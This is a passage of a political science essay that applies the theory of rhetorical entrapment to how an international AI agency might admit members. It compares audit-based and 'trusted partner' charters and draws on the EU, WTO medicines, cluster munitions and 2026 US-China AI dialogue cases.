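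The American counterpart, Pax Silica, does not claim to be open to all. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, and about two dozen countries have joined. The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* describes an undated draft letter, seen by Reuters, in which the State Department would tell 35 partner governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with rival initiatives because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* paraphrases an American official as saying that a country could hardly present itself as a trusted partner while joining a competing Chinese initiative. Reuters could not determine when the State Department would send the letter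 or whether it might change the text first.

### Medicines and cluster bombs

Two cases outside the EU and NATO show that entrapment can happen in a community less close-knit than the EU, though neither involves admitting a member.

Jean-Frédéric Morin and Richard Gold applied the idea to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in *Consensus-seeking, Distrust and Rhetorical Entrapment* (2010). At Doha in 2001, WTO members declared that patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health. But a government that overrode a patent could do so mainly to supply its own market, which did little to help poor countries without drug factories. The United States blocked a solution at the end of 2002, but in August 2003 the members agreed to let factories in one country copy patented medicines for another.

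A government that had signed the Doha declaration could not easily defend leaving poor countries without medicines, but the members attached so many conditions to the permission that it was hardly usable. In the following years only Rwanda imported medicines under it, from a single Canadian company. Morin and Gold connect this disappointing result to negotiators who sought consensus without trusting one another. An AI agency might likewise concede applicants access to a model in principle, then require licences, monitored data centres and separate approval for each use.

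Margarita Petrova's *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016) studies how Britain went from obstructing a ban on cluster munitions to becoming one of its champions. These weapons scatter small bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. In Oslo in February 2007, Britain and other governments promised a treaty against cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm. Britain wanted to keep one type, the M85, whose bomblets were supposed to destroy themselves, and said very few of them failed. Researchers who examined M85 strikes in southern Lebanon found that far more had failed than tests suggested. In May 2008 Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions, despite opposition from parts of the military.

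Britain's excuse was a safety claim, and it failed because outsiders could check it. If the failure rate had been secret, the government could have kept repeating its figure. As her title suggests, Petrova also gives weight to enticement, since a government that changed sides could claim credit for leading. A reluctant AI power might likewise find it easier to admit a country if it could present the decision as its own idea.

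### Which conditions an AI agency would meet

Schimmelfennig's conditions for entrapment were demanding even for Europe in the 1990s, and an AI agency would meet only some of them.

The democracies in the Global Partnership form a community with its own values, but the members of a universal body hardly do. All members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, agreed to a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Russia, Iran and others had strongly opposed the approach promoted mainly by western countries and wanted states to keep control. Governments that agree on a text after such a quarrel share its wording, but they probably don't feel that they belong to one community.

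Frequent dealings are easier to provide, because officials in any agency would meet often. A government that expected to need votes on chip exports next month would have reason to protect its reputation now.

There are many public commitments on AI, perhaps too many. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi argues that AI governance has an excess of principles, declarations and advisory bodies without binding authority. If he is right, a minister who breaks one of these promises can expect little attention. By contrast, the candidates for NATO and EU membership in the 1990s could quote a few famous texts that everyone involved knew.

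The United States, the most powerful potential member, has also been careful about what it endorses. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Applicants can't credibly accuse a government of betraying a principle it openly rejects. But an agency would exist only if the United States had changed its position or stayed out, and in the first case applicants could quote its new statements.

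The condition that the values be consistent with one another is the hardest to meet. Openness favors admitting the applicant, and so does safety if the danger is worldwide and the agency's rules must reach every country that could build a dangerous system. But safety is also a strong reason to refuse, because criminals or hostile states could steal a model from an applicant with weak security, and an applicant with weak laws could misuse one.

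Opponents of EU enlargement similarly argued that widening would endanger deepening, but this argument failed against Germany, which wanted both. Advocates of admitting a country to an AI agency could also say that they want both openness and safety, but they would then have to prove that the country is secure. That is harder than proving that it holds free elections, because much of the evidence is secret. A member can say that its intelligence service has doubts it cannot share, and nobody can publicly show that the member is being inconsistent.

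Two further features would make the excuse last longer than the EU's excuse that it lacked the capacity to absorb new members. If a new EU member disappoints, the others can withhold money, as they did with Hungary, but nobody can recall a stolen model. The necessary level of security would also rise as the systems became more powerful, so an applicant could spend three years meeting a standard and then be told, truthfully, that it was no longer enough. Candidates for the EU had to keep adopting new laws too, but the level of democracy required of them did not keep rising in the same way.

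It is also unclear whether a dispute over admission to an AI agency would be about the community's identity, as it plainly was in the EU. If the agency mainly guards models, admission would look more like granting a security clearance, which governments refuse without embarrassment. An agency that claims to represent humanity would find it harder to explain turning applicants away.

The last condition, that the candidate meets the standard and has credible advocates, depends on whether there is a standard that outsiders can see.

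### One applicant and two charters

Suppose a middle-income country applies to an agency that writes safety rules and gives its members access to a powerful model. The country has a competent testing institute, one large data centre and good relations with both the United States and China. One member wants to keep it out, mainly because it competes with that member for investors. The agency could have one of two charters. Under the first, any state may join if it passes a published set of audits that existing members must also pass. Under the second, members may admit "trusted partners". Both charters require the members' consent, so the reluctant member can vote no in either case.

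If the country passes the audits, then under the first charter the reluctant member can hardly dispute the value, since it signed the charter and has submitted to the same audits. It could argue that security should sometimes outweigh openness, but the audits already measure security. It could propose tougher audits, but it would then have to pass them itself.

Discrediting the speaker is also difficult, because the applicant relies on the auditors' report, not its own word. The reluctant member would have to attack inspectors whose judgement it accepts in its own case. It could point out that the applicant's loudest supporter is a chip manufacturer's government, but that wouldn't change the test results.

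A member that wants to keep a rival out can best respond by denying that the audit report supports admission. It can argue that audits describe a data centre only on the day of the visit, and that Hungary has shown how much a member can change in ten years. It could also cite a secret intelligence warning. Other members would probably accept one such warning, but they would become suspicious if it claimed to have secret evidence against every rival. Its position would be much stronger if the charter didn't require existing members to undergo the audits too, because it could then demand impossible standards without having to meet them itself.

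Under the second charter, the reluctant member doesn't need to dispute anything. It can praise openness among trusted partners and add that trust takes time. It can discredit the applicant solely for its ties to other countries, as the American draft letter threatens to do with countries that join Chinese initiatives. It can always deny that the value supports the applicant's claim, because the members decide what trust means. Passing an audit helps the applicant, but nobody promised that it would be enough.

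The applicant's only good argument is to compare itself with existing members. If the club has already admitted a country with worse security and equally close ties to China, the applicant can ask why it should be treated differently, as Hungary did when it reminded the EC of Spain and Portugal. Admitting many countries under a vague rule therefore gradually creates a standard, even if the club didn't intend one.

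The two charters can lead to different decisions about the same country. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model leaks through the applicant, and that a leak would do the reluctant member 100 units of harm. The expected harm from admission is then 1 unit. Refusal visibly breaks a rule under the audit charter, so the harm from lost standing is 1.5 units there, compared with 0.5 under the other charter. The member would therefore admit the applicant under the audit charter and refuse it under the other.

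| | Audit charter | Trusted-partner charter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of admitting | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of refusing | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Decision | admit | refuse |
| Expected cost of admitting if a leak costs 300 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision then | refuse | refuse |

The reluctant member admits the country whenever the chance of a leak is smaller than its loss from refusing divided by its loss from a leak. That limit is 1.5 percent under the audit charter and 0.5 percent under the other charter. If the agency acquires a more dangerous model and the loss from a leak rises to 300, the limit under the audit charter falls to 0.5 percent, and the applicant would have to halve its risk to regain its chance of admission. Shame would keep working only if it grew as fast as the danger, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

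If the agency offered the applicant its rules but no access to the model, the applicant would have nothing to leak, and the reluctant member would have little to lose by agreeing under either charter. Talk of safety and openness therefore seems most likely to secure the kind of membership that existing members mind least, similar to the association the EC offered its candidates.

### Seats for the capable

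A bargaining theorist would say that the agency will admit powerful countries whatever anyone has professed. A country that can build dangerous AI without the agency's model may be a bigger risk outside the agency than inside it. Suppose such a country could cause an accident that does 100 units of damage to a member reluctant to admit it, and the chance of the accident is 2 percent if the country stays out and 1 percent if it joins and accepts the rules. The member's expected damage is then 2 units if the country stays out and 1 if it joins, so the member would admit it out of self-interest, even if no one accused the member of hypocrisy.

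Relations between the United States and China in 2026 fit this view. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes both announcements. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments didn't need a common vocabulary to reach this agreement, let alone common values.

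In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the purpose was to prevent risks and misunderstandings. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

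China was included in the conversation because of what it can build, but it did not get the benefits that Washington reserves for its friends. Days before the meeting, the United States had stepped up its efforts to restrict China's access to advanced AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Here again, bargaining explains both why China was included in talks about rules and why the United States restricted its access to the technology.

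The dialogue is still a weak test of entrapment, because the two governments only agreed to talk and neither was seeking admission to a club. It shows that capability can be enough to get a government a seat, which entrapment theorists never denied. Their theory concerns candidates that existing members could refuse without much harm to themselves, such as Hungary in 1993.

Kazakhstan's position comes closer to that. American officials celebrated its entry into Pax Silica in June 2026, and it could quote their praise if Washington now asked it to choose between the two groups. But it also has critical minerals that the United States wants, so American interests could easily explain why it was allowed to stay in both. A more informative case would be a country with no minerals, chips or leading AI companies that met a club's published conditions but had an opponent inside the club. If the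 opponent gave way without compensation, and its officials' papers showed that they feared looking hypocritical, an AI club would have been trapped in the way Schimmelfennig describes.
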